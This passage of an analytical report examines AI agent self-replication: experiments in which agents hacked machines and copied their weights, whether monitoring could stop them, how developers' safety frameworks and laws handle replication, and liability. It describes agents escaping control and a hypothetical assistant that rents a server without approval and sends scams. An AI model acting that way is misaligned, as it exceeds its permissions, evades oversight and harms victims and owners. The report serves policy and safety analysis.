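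Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports the same expectation about large transfers. In the article, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself, because it needs too much hardware. He considers self-replication a warning about the future and, for now, less urgent than familiar crimes such as ransomware and password theft.

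Palisade has the better experimental evidence. Its agents completed a chain of copies, and each copy worked without the machine it came from. Min therefore concludes in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough. Commercial models also became much better at the task within a year. Mandiant's figures also support Palisade's case, because they show that intruders often go unnoticed for weeks, even at organisations that can afford professional help.

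None of this shows that monitoring would fail. Air and colleagues say their targets lacked the defences a real company would have, including web application firewalls, limits on repeated requests, and software that detects intruders. Nobody was trying to catch the agents, so the trials don't measure how often somebody would have succeeded. METR's argument has a similar gap. METR considers the obstacles an agent would face and judges that none is decisive, but an agent has to get past all of them, and several moderate obstacles together can keep R below 1.

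The security specialists draw on long experience with intruders and a sound point about file sizes, but they don't cite a test in which ordinary monitoring caught a copying agent. The point about file sizes applies mainly to whole models on company networks. It is much weaker for an assistant made of a few text files, or on a home network that nobody monitors. O'Reilly and Watkins were commenting in May 2026 on models that needed data-centre GPUs. Anthropic's October study of small models on cheap devices weakens the argument from size, though its test networks had no real defences either.

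An expert survey also suggests that ordinary security would not cancel out the danger. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports experts' estimates of what would happen if the ability to make such worms became widely available. The median estimated chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and these are guesses about an event that hasn't happened. The respondents also disagreed about which safeguards would help most, so the survey gives defenders little guidance on where to start.

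Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "stop". O'Reilly means noticing an agent inside a company before it gets far, while Ladish means eliminating every copy in the world after it has spread, so someone could agree with both. Someone could also think that rogue agents would be very hard to eliminate but doubt that they could do catastrophic damage, especially if governments responded by tightening controls on sales of new GPUs.

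The specialists are probably right about large models on well-run company networks, where copying would produce several signs at once and somebody is paid to look for them. Ladish's warning is more convincing for small models on neglected devices, if such models learn to carry out every step of copying themselves. Copied assistants are between these two cases, since they are hard to notice but easy to cut off as long as they depend on a few cooperative companies.

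Researchers could test the first of these judgements by releasing a copying agent on a closed replica of a company's network and counting the copies it made before somebody stopped it. The replica would have the usual monitoring and a security team that didn't know when to expect the agent. None of the Palisade, Toronto or Anthropic trials included such a team.

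## Where developers and governments draw the line

AI companies test new models before release, so they can act before there is anything for a security team to find. Several publish rules on which test results call for stronger safeguards or a delay. Replication was prominent in the earliest of these rules but is much less prominent now.

### Anthropic

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which named two sources of catastrophic risk: people misusing AI, and AI systems acting and replicating on their own. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate. Anthropic promised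 to pause training if a model reached level 3 before the safeguards for that level were ready.

The replication test had five sample tasks, each expected to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded in one of ten tries, and it reached level 3 if it passed at least half of the tasks. Only one of the five involved spreading from machine to machine, and another was an ordinary programming job. A model could therefore have set off the replication trigger without copying itself. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

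Most of the level 3 security measures were meant to keep out human thieves, because Anthropic worried more about somebody stealing the weights and misusing them than about the model replicating itself. It thought a level 3 model would be unlikely to get past even simple security or survive for long in the outside world, though it saw a small risk that later improvements would let a stolen model spread. Anthropic guessed that a model able to replicate indefinitely in the real world would belong at level 4, for which it had only sketched the safeguards.

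In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for level 3 safeguards.

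By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of programming tasks that take two to eight hours. Autonomous replication appeared only in parentheses, as an example of another capability that might deserve similar attention. The thresholds that did require stronger safeguards were about weapons and automating AI research.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the checkpoint. Air and colleagues write that it also dropped replication from the level 3 thresholds entirely, but version 2.2 already had no replication threshold. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, mentions replication only in its changelog.

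Anthropic's (2026) explanation of the rewrite gives three general reasons and doesn't discuss replication. The reasons are that it had been much harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the highest levels in place alone. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

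The argument about unclear thresholds is convincing for biology, where laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results arrive. It is weaker for replication, because researchers can see within hours whether a copy is running on a closed network, although it is still unclear how often an agent would succeed against real defences. The argument about other developers is stronger. The models that copied their own weights in the Palisade trials came from Alibaba, and no promise by Anthropic would have affected them.

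Dropping the trigger has probably made little difference to Anthropic's security so far. The company put level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025, mainly because of chemical and biological weapons, and it says it will keep protections at least as strong. But the public lost a commitment to test for replication and to act on the result.

The first version counted a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks its containment measures had to address. The security standard in version 2.2 was instead about theft and tampering by malicious people. Under version 3.4, which partly fills this gap, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of its critical AI development and search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and sandboxing among the measures for blocking a misaligned model.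 A Claude model that tried to copy itself out of the company would now count as a case of misalignment.

Anthropic gave reasons other than self-copying for its recent decisions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company said it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, based on what it expects from future models. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A developer may therefore hold back a model that is good at copying itself, but for some other reason.

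### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked "model autonomy", which included replication, as one of four kinds of risk that could hold back a release. In version 2, "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" is one of five research categories, where a strong result does not by itself stop a release. These categories cover capabilities that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company is still developing threat models and tests for them, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

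According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that replication was plausible or measurable. The Palisade and Toronto experiments make both much harder to doubt, and a population of copies that nobody can list is a good example of something irreversible.

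Severity is the difficult criterion to meet. OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The experts in GovAI's survey expected AI-enabled worms to cause tens of billions of dollars in damage a year, which is below that threshold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this way of deciding. As he reads it, OpenAI doesn't consider replication worrying unless someone can identify a specific harm that comes with it. He argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes other aspects of the new version but welcomes the research categories.

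Mowshowitz has a point, because copying makes many harms harder to stop, and a framework that considers each harm separately will tend to underrate copying. But a threshold also needs a matching safeguard. The replication trigger in Anthropic's first policy, for example, led mostly to better protection against theft, which doesn't stop an assistant that copies a few text files.

OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity, so it might hold back a model that could spread by breaking into well-defended machines. But an assistant that already has a hosting login could use it to set up a copy without breaking into anything.

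Google DeepMind made a similar change. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that level and added levels for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. In September 2025, the company extended this work to models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down.

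### What a test of one model can miss

These thresholds mostly apply to models, but the risk from a personal assistant depends just as much on its permissions. For example, most leading models can probably already install an assistant on a rented server. A threshold set at that level would apply equally to an assistant that can only read mail and one with a hosting login and a payment card, if both use the same model. A much higher threshold would apply to neither.

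Developers have good reason to test models with generous resources and access, because they can't know what permissions their customers will grant. Anthropic's first policy called for the best available harness and, for some tasks, a funded cloud account. Such tests help a company decide how closely to guard a model's weights, but they are less useful for deciding which of ten million assistants should need approval to rent a server.

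Anthropic's current policy has one threshold that depends on how people use a model, so the same model could meet it in one job but not in another. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act alone and in secret. But the threshold is only about sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and Anthropic has in mind AI companies and governments. An assistant that copied itself to send out scams would fall far short of it.

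A company that hosts assistants could draw the same kind of line for copying. Its rule requiring approval to rent servers would have to apply no matter which model an assistant uses, since assistants can switch models.

For open-weight models, a developer can apply a threshold only once, before release. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a level 3 model might be unable to pass its safety tests if the weights were public, since anyone could train the safeguards away. Those tests were about catastrophic misuse, but the same reasoning applies to replication. Open-weight models are now widely used. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that open models processed about a third of all text on the service in late 2025.

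Replication tests would be useful even if they never delayed a release. Claude models improved greatly in the Palisade trials in less than a year, and the best open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies published replication results for each new model, defenders would have some warning of what freely downloadable models would soon be able to do.

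### What official texts ask for

The EU's AI Act mentions self-replication in its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, as one of the risks that general-purpose models may pose. The code of practice for such models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further by requiring signatories to assess the risk of humans losing control of a model. It lists self-replication as one possible source of that risk but doesn't define the term or set a success rate at which a company has to act. Signatories must therefore consider self-replication but have a lot of freedom in how they test for it.

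These duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that copied itself across four countries in the Palisade chain, would stay under the limit unless its developer trained it on more than about 62 trillion tokens. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but someone would first have to show that the designation is warranted. The limit makes sense for dangers that grow with a model's size, but it fits replication badly because a small model has the advantage of being able to run on more machines.

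California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, a lower threshold than OpenAI's. GovAI asked its experts about worm attacks causing $10 billion or more in damage, which is at least ten times the law's threshold.

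The first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, lists autonomous replication and adaptation among the capabilities that could help an AI system escape control. It is a scientific review and imposes no obligations.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory sets the most specific limits. Its researchers define self-replication, test models for it, and judge the results against two lines. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or released further. In the first version of their report, from July 2025, most models were below the yellow line for self-replication, but some reasoning models were above it. The February 2026 update by Liu and colleagues covers five risks, and self-replication is still one of them. The laboratory can't make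 other developers respect its lines, though, and many of the models it tests come from companies in other countries.

### Who answers for a copy nobody asked for

A company could forbid unauthorised copies in its terms of use, but those terms bind the user, and an assistant might break them without the user's knowledge. For hosted assistants such as Dots and Muse, technical limits and approval steps are likely to matter more. OpenClaw's code is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change the software and disclaims liability for the results. An owner whose OpenClaw assistant copies itself can therefore expect little compensation from OpenClaw's developers.

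Suppose the woman's assistant rents a second server without asking, and the copy there starts sending out scams. If the assistant used her hosting account, she will get the bill. She may also owe the victims something, but that is less certain. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

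A court would probably be just as unwilling to blame the woman's assistant instead of a person. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to speak to customers, while she is a customer using software that others wrote. The outcome might depend largely on whether she took reasonable care, for example by requiring the assistant to get her approval before renting anything.

Criminal law fits such cases less well. Morris's conviction depended on his intention to enter other people's computers. An owner whose assistant breaks into a server on its own initiative has no such intention, so perhaps nobody would be guilty of the break-in. A person who releases a spreading agent on purpose, however, is in much the same position as Morris.

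In the EU, the maker may be liable instead. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects that injure people or destroy their private data, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A victim might therefore have a claim against a company that sells a hosted assistant, but probably not against volunteers who wrote a free harness.

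To bring any of these claims, the victim must know whose assistant it was. If a copy has opened an account under an invented name, the victim may have nobody to sue unless the hosting company's records lead back to the original assistant.
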